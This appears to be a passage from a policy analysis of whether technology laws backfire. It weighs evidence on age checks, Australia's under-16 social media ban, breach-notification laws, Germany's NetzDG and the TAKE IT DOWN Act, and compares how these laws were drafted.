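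Brown and colleagues found two conflicting hints about how the laws affect children. People aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, and teenagers may behave similarly. But viewing on home computers fell further in households with children than in those without, possibly because some of the viewers had been children. The laws also leave out social media. In a 2023 survey the researchers cite, 38 percent of the teenagers who deliberately watched pornography did so on social media every week, compared with 44 percent who used pornography sites.

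### Britain's checks

Britain's Online Safety Act has required "highly effective" age checks on pornography since 25 July 2025, and a single national regulator, Ofcom, enforces it. Britain's ten most popular pornography sites all now check ages, as do most of the top 100, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026). Adults in Britain can use Pornhub if they prove their age, but those in most American states with age-check laws cannot use it at all.

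That may explain why evasion looks smaller in Britain. Daily users of VPN apps doubled to about 1.5 million, but only temporarily, according to the UK government's *Children's circumvention behaviours online*. Even if all of the roughly 750,000 extra users wanted pornography, they would be few compared with the 11.3 million people who visited Pornhub in August 2024. Pornhub had 9.8 million visitors a year later, The Independent (2025) reported. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* counts more than 69 million completed checks at 32 services in the second half of 2025, so a great many people complied. Still, Ofcom reports that traffic fell sharply at many sites with checks and rose at some without them.

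Ofcom has also recorded what children do online, which no American study has done. It tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14 from October 2025 to March 2026. Eight percent visited a pornography site. Half of those children reached only sites with age checks, and the other half, 4 percent of all the children, reached at least one site without them. YouthLink Scotland's *Age Checks Helping Make Online Experiences Safer for UK Children* reports Ofcom's finding that 87 percent of the visits lasted under 30 seconds.

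These numbers are what we would expect if the checks were turning children away, but also if most children had arrived by accident and left, as they might have done before July 2025. An earlier Ofcom study, published in May 2025, before the checks began, found that about 8 percent of the same age group visited a pornography site in a month. The later study found the same share, but the two may not have counted over the same length of time, so the comparison is inconclusive. Both studies left out 15- to 17-year-olds, who are probably the keenest to get in. In the later study, one child accounted for more than half of the total time that all the children spent on these sites, and Ofcom removed that child from the totals. The exclusion is statistically sensible, but a law that stopped nearly everyone except the heaviest user would leave much of the problem unsolved.

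### Australia's ban on accounts

Since 10 December 2025, ten large platforms in Australia, including YouTube, TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat, have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Parents cannot consent on a child's behalf. Children and parents face no penalty, but a platform can be fined up to A$49.5 million, an amount the government plans to double, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

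The official evaluation, eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), questioned the same 803 children aged 10 to 15, and their parents, just before the ban and three months into it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Has an account on a covered platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a covered platform in the past four weeks, ages 10–12 | 78.9% | 74.8% |
| Used a covered platform in the past four weeks, ages 13–15 | 92.4% | 87.8% |
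| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Child used social media and parent did not know, ages 10–12 | 35.4% | 49.1% |

About seven in ten of the children who had accounts kept at least one. The children who lost theirs made up 13 percent of the whole sample, and most of them kept watching without an account. Only 3 percent of the sample had stopped using the platforms. Watching without an account is still some improvement, because strangers cannot message the child and the platform has less information about what will keep her watching.

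Some activity moved to other services. More children used Pinterest and BeReal, which were not on the regulator's list, and Reddit, which was. This shift is not obviously a failure, because messaging services such as WhatsApp are exempt, and a child who talks to her friends there instead of scrolling through TikTok may be better off.

eSafety's figures come without a comparison group, but the University of Newcastle followed 408 adolescents, including some whom the ban does not cover. More than 85 percent of those under 16 were still using the platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use held steady among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16. If use was rising anyway, the ban did a little more than the before-and-after figures suggest.

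*Why Bans Fail* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) estimates compliance by comparing 14- and 15-year-olds with older teenagers. In March and April, 63.8 percent of the younger group had used a banned platform in the past week, against 87.1 percent of those aged 16 to 18. Assuming the younger group would have matched the older group's rate without the ban, the paper estimates that 27 percent of those who would have used a platform were complying. Younger teenagers use social media somewhat less even without a ban, which would make that estimate too high.

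By June compliance had fallen to 6 percent, according to the Max Planck Society's *Social media* (2026), with 92 percent of 14- and 15-year-olds on a banned platform. The fall looks too steep to take at face value. If the researchers used the same formula as before, about 98 percent of the older teenagers, whom the ban does not cover, must also have been using the platforms, up from 87 percent two months earlier. Something other than defiance probably raised the figures for both age groups, perhaps a difference in who answered, although compliance also fell sharply among teenagers who took part both times. Two of the seven researchers hold shares in a company that makes tools for limiting screen time, which in a sense compete with a ban.

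Most children who still had an account did not need a clever workaround. Half told eSafety that the platform had never asked them to confirm their age, and 37 percent said their account listed them as 16 or over. Some of those false ages may date from the old minimum age of 13, because a child who joined at ten by claiming to be 13 is listed as 16 when she is 13. Adults are also helping again. A quarter of the teenagers who kept using the platforms told Bursztyn and colleagues that a parent, older sibling or other adult had helped them open a new account after they lost their own.

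### Is a small reduction worth having?

The Australian government defends its social media ban by comparing it to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). The comparison is partly fair. Many Americans under 21 drink, yet road deaths among young people fell when states raised the drinking age to 21. A law that many people break can still protect those who obey it and some of those who find it inconvenient to break.

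Social media differs from alcohol because a child who gives it up alone loses touch with friends who still use it. Teenagers who complied told Bursztyn and colleagues that they felt less pressure to check their phones and spent more quality time with family and friends, but were more bored and found it harder to keep up with friends. On average, 14- and 15-year-olds said 68 percent of their peers would have to quit before they would quit too. Few have quit, so those who do have a reason to return.

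Supporters of the ban can also use this finding. A ten-year-old whose classmates have not yet joined is already past that threshold, and the ban only has to keep her there. One parent told eSafety that their older daughter had been the only child in her group without TikTok, and that they were glad to finally have some support in setting limits for a younger child. The share of parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allow fell from 22.6 to 17.3 percent. The Max Planck Society makes the strongest version of this argument, that the ban comes too late for today's teenagers but could, if enforced, change what the next generation thinks is normal.

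So far the figures do not show younger children benefiting more than older ones. Use among 10- to 12-year-olds fell by 4.1 points, about the same as among older children, and in a sample of 336 a fall that size could be chance. The increase in parents who did not know about their child's use is more troubling. If it means more children are hiding their accounts, that would be a perverse effect, because those children are less likely to ask for help when something goes wrong. But parents may also have become more willing to say "not that I'm aware of" once the law made it awkward to admit they knew.

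All of these studies measured a ban that platforms were barely enforcing. In October the communications minister, Anika Wells, announced that the government would sue Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat, as The News International reported in *Australia to sue 5 tech giants over under-16 social media ban* (2026). In November the country's highest court heard challenges to the law (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026). Proper age checks would close the easiest way around the ban, but might send more children to VPNs or unmoderated services.

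eSafety can test the supporters' argument because it questioned 4,121 children before the ban and plans to follow them for two years. The ten-year-olds in that group will be twelve at the end of 2027. If the argument is right, far fewer of them will have accounts than twelve-year-olds did in 2025.

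## Laws whose predicted backfire did not appear or cannot yet be judged

Most of the laws described so far are well known because something went wrong with them, or seemed to. A list of failures cannot show what causes failure. For example, vague wording in all ten laws on such a list would be weak evidence that vagueness causes failure if ninety out of a hundred harmless technology laws were just as vague. The failures need to be compared with laws that critics also expected to backfire but that, as far as anyone can tell, did not.

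American data-breach laws and a German law on illegal posts are the closest examples of laws whose predicted backfire did not appear. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes platforms remove intimate pictures published without consent, drew similar warnings, but its removal duty is less than seven months old, too recent to judge. Three laws are too few to prove that a drafting feature is safe, but one law that did not backfire is enough to show that its features do not always cause a backfire.

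### Letters about stolen data

Since July 2003, California has required companies that lose residents' personal data to tell the people affected. By the end of 2009, 45 states had similar laws, and now all 50 do. Most cover a person's name together with something a thief could use, such as a card number or a driving-licence number. The law of the customer's home state applies, so an Oregon shop that loses a Californian's details has to follow California's rules.

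Legislators hoped that letters telling customers about a data breach would prompt them to cancel a card or freeze their credit files, which makes it hard for a thief to open an account in their names. They also hoped companies would protect data better to avoid having to send the letters. The law professor Fred Cate objected that a letter is too little if breaches cause real harm and a needless expense if they don't. He also warned that people who receive too many letters may stop paying attention. A law that required a letter for every trivial breach could then protect people less than one that required only a few.

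In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated that state disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent. They used the identity thefts that victims reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. States adopted the laws in different years, so each could be compared with states that had not yet done so. Counting breaches would not have tested the laws, because companies had previously been free not to report them and reported breaches rose after the laws passed.

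The comparison between states would be misleading if those with a growing identity theft problem had passed laws sooner. In an earlier draft, which estimated the effect at 5.7 percent, Romanosky and colleagues found no sign that states with more identity theft acted sooner. Chance played a large part in the timing. Joe Simitian, who co-wrote California's law, credited its passage partly to a spelling error and a news story on page three.

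If the 6.1 percent reduction applies only to identity thefts caused by company breaches, it would prevent about two in every hundred identity thefts, since breaches caused at most 35 percent of the thefts whose origin was known. However, the regression used all reported thefts, because most victims don't know how the thief got their details. If the reduction applies to that total, the effect is about three times as large.

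Econometricians have since found that this kind of regression can mislead when states adopt a law at different times and its effect changes over the years. Kesari (2024) used a newer synthetic control method that allows for different adoption dates, with FTC reports going back to 2000. According to the abstract on the blog of the consumer group Public Citizen, requiring companies to notify customers and letting customers sue had little effect on reported identity theft. Laws that also made companies notify a state regulator cut it by about 10 percent, while laws that required notice even of low-risk breaches raised it by about 4 percent.

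Notice fatigue would produce such a rise. But breach letters often tell people how to report identity theft to the FTC, so more letters could also lead to more reports even if thefts did not increase. The two explanations are hard to separate with Kesari's data.

Researchers disagree about whether breach notification laws made companies more careful. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* compared firms in states that adopted the laws at different times and found that firms had significantly fewer breaches afterwards. They were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls. Vaaler (2023), in *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could*, argues that the laws give firms only a weak incentive to invest and that firms may insure themselves against the cost instead. Because the laws make more breaches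 public, they should raise the recorded count, so a fall in that count is stronger evidence that the laws worked than a flat or rising count is that they failed.

The drafting may explain why the laws did so little damage. They require a company to send letters, not to delete or stop anything, so over-compliance causes little harm beyond extra letters. The fines are small for a large company. Among states that set a maximum fine, the limit ranged from $10,000 in Arizona to $500,000 in Florida. California's law covers only unencrypted data, so a company knows in advance that it can avoid the duty by encrypting its data.

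Breach-notification laws, like FOSTA-SESTA, give companies a reason not to look for problems, because a company has nothing to report until it discovers a breach. But outsiders often discover the breach first, as when a bank notices that fifty defrauded customers all shopped at the same store. This kind of outside detection may be missing when AI developers have to report their own safety incidents.

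### Germany's fines for illegal posts

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) came into force in October 2017. It required social networks with more than two million registered users in the country to remove plainly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and other illegal posts generally within seven days. Systematic failure could bring a fine of up to €50 million, according to *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026).

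Critics predicted that companies would remove far too much content. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet, said they had an incentive to do so because they faced drastic fines for removing too little and no legal consequences for removing too much. Craigslist had faced a similar imbalance when it closed its personal ads.

Early estimates were for 25,000 complaints to the authorities and 500 fine proceedings a year. Far fewer complaints arrived at first, and Digiday's *Like taking a sledgehammer to fix a wristwatch* reported speculation that platforms were deleting posts too eagerly. The low number could equally mean that platforms were handling complaints well, or that users did not know where to complain.

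The Act also made platforms publish reports every six months if they received more than 100 complaints a year. The first covered January to June 2018:

| Platform | Items reported | Share that led to action |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1,704 | 21.2% |
| Twitter | 264,818 | 10.8% |
| YouTube | 214,827 | 27.1% |

All three companies rejected most complaints, so they were not deleting whatever anyone reported. Counter Extremism Project's *Germany's NetzDG* (2019) concluded that the Act had neither provoked mass requests for removal nor forced platforms to "take down, ask later". HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse, believes that platforms removed too little. In a test before a federal election, HateAid and the campaign group Reset found that Facebook removed a third more illegal posts when they reported them under the Act than when they used Facebook's own rules. HateAid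 campaigns for stricter moderation, but its test at least compared similar cases.

A removal rate does not show whether a platform removed the right posts. If 20 of 100 complaints are justified, a platform that deletes 20 lawful posts and keeps every illegal one will report the same rate as a platform that gets every case right. The reports also left out many removals. Facebook made its NetzDG form difficult to complete, which helps explain why it reported so few complaints, and it removed far more posts under its own community standards. In 2019 the German authorities fined it €2 million for publishing incomplete figures. Heldt (2019), in *Reading between the lines and the numbers*, judged the reports unsuitable as a basis for further lawmaking.

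Researchers had not settled what counts as over-removal. Four years after the Act passed, Liesching (2021), in *Das NetzDG in der praktischen Anwendung*, was still identifying possible criteria. *Removal of online hate speech in numbers* (Gollatz, Riedl and Pohlmann, 2018) observed that politicians read the first figures according to their earlier positions. The governing Christian Democrats saw no over-removal, while opponents of the law saw their concerns confirmed. The crude forecast that platforms would delete nearly everything reported was wrong, but the public data cannot rule out that platforms tightened their general rules to avoid fines.

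There is some evidence that the Act reduced the harm it targeted. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, by Rafael Jiménez-Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz, associates it with fewer hateful posts and fewer hate crimes. The crime finding comes from a comparison of towns, in which attacks on refugees fell more where the far right had a larger following on social media. But such attacks had peaked by 2016, and the places with the most violence might have seen the largest falls without the Act. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two randomised trials with 200,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, in which hiding offensive comments did not change how people behaved. If Germans responded similarly, the Act may have removed hateful posts without making their authors less hateful.

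Industry-funded research has claimed that the Act also cut investment, but this remains unproven. The Act exempted networks with fewer than two million German users, which covers almost every start-up, although investors might worry about a company outgrowing the exemption. The European Union's data protection regulation also took effect in May 2018, less than five months after companies had to start meeting NetzDG's deadlines, so either law could explain a fall in German investment relative to American investment. A convincing test would compare German social networks with French ones, which faced the same data protection rules, and with German online shops, which NetzDG did not cover.

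Several features of the Act could have kept over-removal down. It covered only speech that was already a crime, as *Right-wing German Hate Speech on Twitter* (2019) points out, so companies did not have to work out the limits of a new offence. The seven-day limit gave them time for difficult cases. Fines punished systematic failure, so companies did not risk one over a single wrong decision. The authorities fined Telegram €5.125 million in 2022 for lacking a complaints channel and a legal representative in Germany, not for its decisions on particular posts.

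Platforms also faced some legal consequences for removing too much, although the Act initially did not address this. German courts ordered Facebook to restore some users' posts, finding that it had broken its contract with them, and in 2021 parliament added an appeal procedure. Researchers can't learn much more from the Act because the EU's Digital Services Act has largely replaced it. Google's *Removals under the Network Enforcement Law* gives 25 August 2023 as the date from which NetzDG no longer applied to YouTube.

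### Forty-eight hours to remove a picture

The criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which can apply to schoolboys who share fake nudes of classmates, has been in force since May 2025. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove an intimate picture, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request. Platforms that fail to do so risk a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026). The duty covers almost any site that hosts users' posts, according to WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026).

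A valid request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the picture, and a brief statement that the sender believes in good faith that the person shown did not consent. The platform does not have to check any of this, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the Act contains no penalty for knowingly false requests. Congress already had a model with more safeguards in the notice system of the 1998 copyright act, which also banned breaking digital locks.

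| | US copyright notices | NetzDG | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | "Expeditiously" | 24 hours if plainly illegal, usually 7 days otherwise | 48 hours |
| Risk of leaving material up | Damages for infringement | Fine for systematic failure | Penalty for each violation |
| Remedy for wrongful removal | Counter-notice; damages for knowingly false notices | Court action; appeal procedure from 2021 | None in the Act |
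| Published figures | Not required | Every six months | Not required |

If a site received 1,000 requests about pictures it could not judge, and ten came from real victims, leaving everything up would risk penalties of more than $500,000. Removing everything would take down 990 lawful pictures, but the site would owe nothing, because the Act protects good-faith removal even when the picture is lawful, as the National Law Review explains. The incentive to remove pictures is stronger than in Germany, where the fines did not depend on single posts.

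Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* (2026) warns that people will file false requests to remove lawful material, especially posts by gay and transgender people and sex workers. It adds that President Trump has promised to use the Act against unflattering posts about himself.

The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), which predicts over-removal, suggests that Congress may have deliberately left out a right of reply to spare victims a second ordeal. With a counter-notice, a man who had posted pictures of his former girlfriend could make her argue for their removal again. The copyright safeguards are also weaker than they look. Gedlu (2026), in *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case*, reports that a federal court in Massachusetts allowed notices based on a sincere belief in infringement, even an unreasonable and self-serving one. Copying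 the copyright rules would therefore have stopped few false requests.

The best argument for a legal duty to remove intimate images posted without consent is an experiment on X, described in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024). Researchers posted AI-made nudes of people who did not exist and reported them in two ways. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours. After three weeks, it had removed none of those reported under its own policy against non-consensual nudity. This was a small test of one company. Copyright seldom helps a victim whose former partner took the photograph, because the photographer usually owns the copyright. The Act gives her a similar legal threat to use against the platform.

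The first months of the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty have produced more warnings than cases. When the duty began, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests and sent warning letters to twelve "nudify" sites. In June the Justice Department seized sites that published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026) calls these the first domain seizures under the Act. In late September the FTC was still inviting complaints (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026), and no FTC lawsuit over the removal duty had come to light.

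The limited evidence on platforms' behaviour suggests that they remove too little rather than too much. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* (2026) checked reporting tools around the deadline and found that some apps had no dedicated option, though Roblox said it would add one on the day of the deadline. In June, Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (2026) called reporting systems onerous and said that most platforms kept reported images visible. Some of that may describe the period before the duty applied.

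The criminal ban has not driven out the people who make fake nudes. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for them, closed a week after the House passed the bill in April 2025, when a service provider cut it off. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tracks three other sites until the end of September. It compares fake-nude activity on each site with a synthetic control built from the site's other pornographic sections. One site's fake-nude section gained about 737 more posts a week than the control predicted. A request board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, gained about 3,300 more than predicted. In a sample of 1,000 threads from that board, 86 percent began with a request for a fake nude, mostly of private people such as classmates and colleagues.

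Displacement from MrDeepfakes can explain only part of the increase. The site hosted fewer than 49,000 posts in seven years, or about 130 a week, although it was probably busier towards the end. Even if all 130 weekly posts had moved to the site that gained 737 a week, they would account for less than a fifth of that site's increase. The increase also began in March, before the vote or the closure. AI image tools were improving quickly, which would increase the number of fakes without increasing the ordinary pornography used for comparison.

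The study is good evidence that the vote and the closure did not stop the trade, but poor evidence that they made it worse. Its data end before the removal duty began. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports that users of such forums know the Act threatens only platforms and people who share the images, and that those who request fakes or teach others to make them carry on.

The effects of the removal duty will be harder to measure than those of the breach laws, because the duty began nationwide on a single day. Techdirt has asked platforms to publish how many requests they receive and reject, and how many pictures they later restore, but the Act does not require them to. Victims can use the FTC's complaints website to report pictures that platforms left up, but the site was not designed for people whose lawful pictures were taken down.

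## Which features of the drafting went with the bad results

The German law on illegal posts and the American breach-notification laws did little visible harm, while FOSTA-SESTA and several others clearly hurt people they were not aimed at. Comparing the wording of these laws may show what made the difference. Critics of laws that backfired tend to blame seven features:

- **Purpose ignored.** The offence consists of an act or an object, whatever the person's purpose and whether or not it harmed anyone.
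- **One-sided penalty.** The law punishes doing too little, while doing too much costs nothing.
- **Knowing is risky.** Knowledge creates liability, so ignorance is safer.
- **No exception.** The law exempts neither the people it protects nor those who work against the harm.
- **Harsh and rigid.** Penalties are severe and officials have no discretion to soften them.
- **Easy to move.** People can take the activity elsewhere cheaply.
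- **No review.** Nothing forces a review or allows a quick correction.

In the table, "harm" means good evidence that a law injured, deterred or shut out people it was not aimed at. It does not mean the law did more harm than good. The entries describe each law as it first applied to the people concerned, before any corrections.

| Law | Result | Purpose ignored | One-sided penalty | Knowing is risky | No exception | Harsh and rigid | Easy to move | No review |
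|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOSTA-SESTA | Harm | partly | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | partly |
| Child pornography laws, US teenagers | Harm | yes | no | partly | yes | partly | no | partly |
| German minimum sentence, 2021 | Harm | yes | no | partly | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Child abuse image laws, AI testers | Harm | yes | no | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes |
| Ban on breaking digital locks | Harm | yes | no | no | partly | partly | yes | no |
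| Encryption export controls | Harm | yes | no | no | partly | no | yes | yes |
| Order against Anthropic, 2026 | Harm | yes | yes | no | yes | partly | partly | no |
| US state age checks | Harm | partly | yes | no | no | partly | yes | partly |
| Intrusion-software controls, 2013 | Little harm | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| NetzDG (Germany) | Little harm | no | partly | no | no | no | partly | no |
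| US breach-notification laws | Little harm | partly | yes | yes | no | no | no | partly |
| COPPA | Unclear | partly | yes | yes | no | no | no | partly |
| British age checks | Unclear | partly | partly | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Australian ban on accounts | Unclear | partly | partly | no | no | no | yes | no |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Unclear | no | yes | no | no | partly | yes | yes |

### Wording that ignores purpose

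The largest gap is in the first column, where six of the eight harmful laws apply regardless of purpose, compared with one of the three that did little harm.

Legislatures choose wording that bans an act regardless of its purpose because purpose is hard to prove. This works well as long as nearly everyone who does the act is a wrongdoer, but new technology can change who does it. Once phones had cameras, Maryland's 1978 child pornography law also caught teenagers, and once cars had locked software, the digital-lock ban also caught safety researchers.

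A law that requires a bad purpose can still have bad results. FOSTA-SESTA's new crime requires intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, but websites still closed lawful sections, partly because they could not tell how courts would interpret "facilitate". The 2013 controls on intrusion software applied regardless of purpose but did little harm, perhaps because European regulators interpreted them leniently until negotiators narrowed them.

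The laws with no exception for well-meaning people are mostly the ones that ignore purpose, since such an exception is one way of taking purpose into account. Exceptions seem to help when they fit the case. German law would probably have protected the Florida couple who photographed themselves, and Australia's ban does not penalize children. The digital-lock ban had an exception for security testing from the start, but it did not suit independent researchers.

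### Removing too much and looking too little

A one-sided penalty makes closing a service the safe choice. Craigslist closed its personals section, Pornhub blocked users in 23 states, and Anthropic cut off Americans along with foreigners. The effect can reach companies far from the harm. Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* describes how Cloudflare, which helps websites stay online, dropped Switter, a social network that sex workers used as a refuge. Cloudflare's general counsel said the company was still trying to work out how officials would apply FOSTA-SESTA to a firm like his.

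The same imbalance did less damage in the breach laws, where over-compliance means sending extra letters, and under NetzDG, which imposed fines only for systematic failure. A one-sided penalty therefore seems most dangerous when a single mistake could be ruinous and the cautious response is to shut something down.

FOSTA-SESTA, COPPA and the laws that worry AI testers all give companies a reason not to look for problems. Mainstream American websites mostly responded to FOSTA-SESTA by removing too much content, but there is some evidence that other sites avoided moderating. Brookings reports that two sites that appeared after Backpage closed, both hosted in Poland, carried notices saying that no operator reviewed or screened their content.

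The problem also exists outside these laws. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2020 inspector general's report on a US government program for sharing information about cyber threats. Many companies joined, but few shared anything useful. CSIS contrasts this with aviation, where companies send incident reports to a research body that circulates them anonymously. It credits that system with significantly improving safety.

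Congress had a chance to remove the incentive in 2018. Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, proposed that courts ignore a website's moderation efforts when deciding whether it was liable for material it had missed. The congressional record of the Senate debate includes a serious objection from a lawyer for the mother of Desiree Robinson, a 16-year-old murdered after a trafficker sold her through Backpage. The lawyer wrote that, because the amendment did not require good faith, it would protect Backpage's moderation practice of deleting incriminating words from advertisements and then publishing them. Adding a good-faith condition could have met much of that objection, but the Act passed without any protection for moderation efforts.

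### Rigid penalties, easy exits and slow repairs

Germany provides the clearest test of any drafting feature, because prosecutors lost the power to drop minor cases in 2021 and regained it in 2024, while the definition of the offence stayed the same. American police and prosecutors kept their discretion throughout, which reduced the harm to teenagers but did not help S.K. or A.H.

Severe penalties also affect people who are never prosecuted, as the website closures of 2018 showed. FOSTA-SESTA widened a trafficking offence that already carried a mandatory minimum sentence of 10 or 15 years, according to the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *Letter to House Leadership on Expanding Federal Sex Trafficking Crimes* (2018).

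Whether an activity can move elsewhere depends on the market as much as on the drafting. Easy movement limits what a law achieves, but it can also reduce the harm the law does, as it did for sex workers and pornography users who found other sites. Movement does more damage when the new sites are harder to police, as the FBI found with foreign advertising sites, and less when most services comply, as with Britain's age checks.

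The evidence that scheduled reviews help is limited. The digital-lock ban has been reviewed every three years since 2000, yet researchers waited until 2015 for a broad security exemption. Germany repaired its law in three years without a scheduled review. The commerce secretary lifted the order against Anthropic in eighteen days. In both of these quick corrections, an official or parliament had the power to act and was under pressure to do so.

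### What people warned of beforehand

Most of these features are visible in a bill's text, and someone usually pointed them out, but that doesn't show whether the predicted harm followed.

| Warning | Who gave it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FOSTA-SESTA would drive traffickers beyond the reach of police | Senator Wyden | Many sites moved abroad and the FBI found victims harder to trace, though it blamed the seizure of Backpage |
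| Its new definition would make trafficking harder to prove | Justice Department | The definition defeated a lawsuit by two victims in 2025; an effect on convictions is unproven |
| It would expose sex workers to more violence | Sex workers | Surveys reported more dangerous clients; police data for nine months showed no clear rise |
| It would end the open internet | Cato Institute | Some services closed, but online speech in general carried on |
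| Germany's higher minimum sentence would catch minor cases | Justice minister | It did |
| NetzDG would cause mass deletion | Many critics | Platforms rejected most complaints |
| Draft US controls on hacking tools would disrupt ordinary security work | Google and others | The US withdrew the draft; similar wording in Europe did little harm |
| People would ignore breach letters if they got too many | Fred Cate | One study is consistent with this |

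The critics were better at identifying who would suffer, and how, than at predicting how many. The clearest example is the forecast that FOSTA-SESTA would end free speech online. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, titled its objection "The Death of an Open Internet". On the day of the Senate vote, the digital rights group EFF said in *In Passing SESTA/FOSTA, Lawmakers Failed to Separate Their Good Intentions* that the bill "silences online speech by forcing Internet platforms to censor their users". Facebook, Reddit and Twitter went on carrying their users' posts, and the courts later read the Act narrowly. But Cato's article was more accurate on specific points, including that moderating a site could become evidence against its owner and that large companies could absorb the legal risk more easily than small ones.

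The American Civil Liberties Union made a milder prediction. It acknowledged that Congress had improved the bill but warned that the remaining uncertainty would change how websites behaved. This warning fairly describes what Craigslist and Cloudflare did.

Exaggeration made the accurate warnings easier to ignore. Reason's *House Passes 'Anti Sex-Trafficking' Bill Opposed by Both DOJ and Trafficking Survivors* (2018) said the Justice Department had declared the bill unconstitutional, but the department had raised a constitutional concern about only one provision.

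Supporters' forecasts were no better. In the congressional record of the House debate, the bill's manager, Martha Roby, promised "tremendous progress towards ending online sex exploitation", but prosecutors used the new crime only a handful of times. Senator Richard Blumenthal assured colleagues that the bill would not criminalise safety advice to sex workers. An appeals court confirmed this, but not until 2023.

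TechFreedom, a think tank that opposes much internet regulation, praised an earlier House draft because it relied on a new crime requiring intent and left out the Senate's broader language about knowingly assisting traffickers. The Committee for Justice's *Coalition Letter in Opposition to FOSTA-SESTA* predicted that the Senate version would not increase convictions. According to Brookings, yearly figures show little sign that prosecutors used the trafficking statute more after 2018. But trafficking prosecutions had been falling since 2015, so the Act may not be the reason.

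Some harms had no such warning. Nobody in 1978 could have been expected to foresee teenagers sending one another videos by phone.

### Why the pattern proves little

Eight harmful laws and three fairly harmless ones are a very small sample. If the results were assigned to the eleven laws at random, the gap for wording that ignores purpose would be at least as large as the one in the table about 28 percent of the time. Testing seven features makes it even more likely that one of them will show a gap by chance.

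The sample is also biased, because most of these laws became famous by going wrong. Suppose that ten of a country's 100 technology laws backfire, and that eight of those ten ignore purpose. If 30 of the 90 harmless laws also ignore purpose, then 21 percent of the laws that ignore purpose backfire, compared with 3 percent of the others. If 72 of the 90 do, then 10 percent of each group backfire.

The same bias appears within single cases. Brookings relays an Associated Press report that prostitution arrests rose in 2018 in Phoenix, San Antonio and Sacramento, with a 58 percent rise in San Antonio between March and August. Reporters had no reason to write about cities where nothing happened, and the study of 153 cities found an average rise of 5.7 percent, which could have been chance.

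Anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each law turned out, and that affects the entries. A researcher who lost money when Hewlett-Packard withdrew from the Tokyo hacking contest might put the intrusion-software controls among the harmful laws. That one change would make the result look much stronger, with purpose-blind wording in seven of nine harmful laws and neither of the harmless ones. Commentators on FOSTA-SESTA are open to the same bias. Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021) and The New Republic both presented the GAO report as support for the Act's critics, although GAO had not separated the Act's effects from those of the Backpage seizure.

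Five harmful laws have no exception for well-meaning people, and four of those also apply regardless of purpose, so these cases cannot show which feature matters more.

### Do expiry dates and reviews help?

Lawmakers' most discussed remedy is the sunset clause, which makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In 1976 Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive sunset laws, covering state agencies, and many states copied it. According to *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, legislatures renewed most programmes under these early laws with little scrutiny. By the 1990s several states had repealed their sunset laws or replaced them with audits.

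The most favourable statistics on sunset provisions come from a 2025 study by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt of about sixty years of state data. *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute, reports that adopting these provisions went with a 27 percent rise in economic output per person within ten years. That would add about 2.4 percentage points to annual growth, more than doubling the usual American rate of roughly 2 percent, which is hard to believe of a rule about reviewing agencies. According to the summary, the effect shrinks considerably once the study excludes poorly matched states. Quandt also works for the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for smaller government.

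Cicero Institute's *New Research* singles out Tennessee, where administrative rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them, and estimates a gain of about $3,000 per person. That estimate is less plausible than the paper's conclusion that an expiry date works only if legislators might really let the law lapse. Texas's review commission saves $17 for every dollar it costs, according to Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026). These figures don't show whether sunset clauses lead legislatures to correct laws that hurt people.

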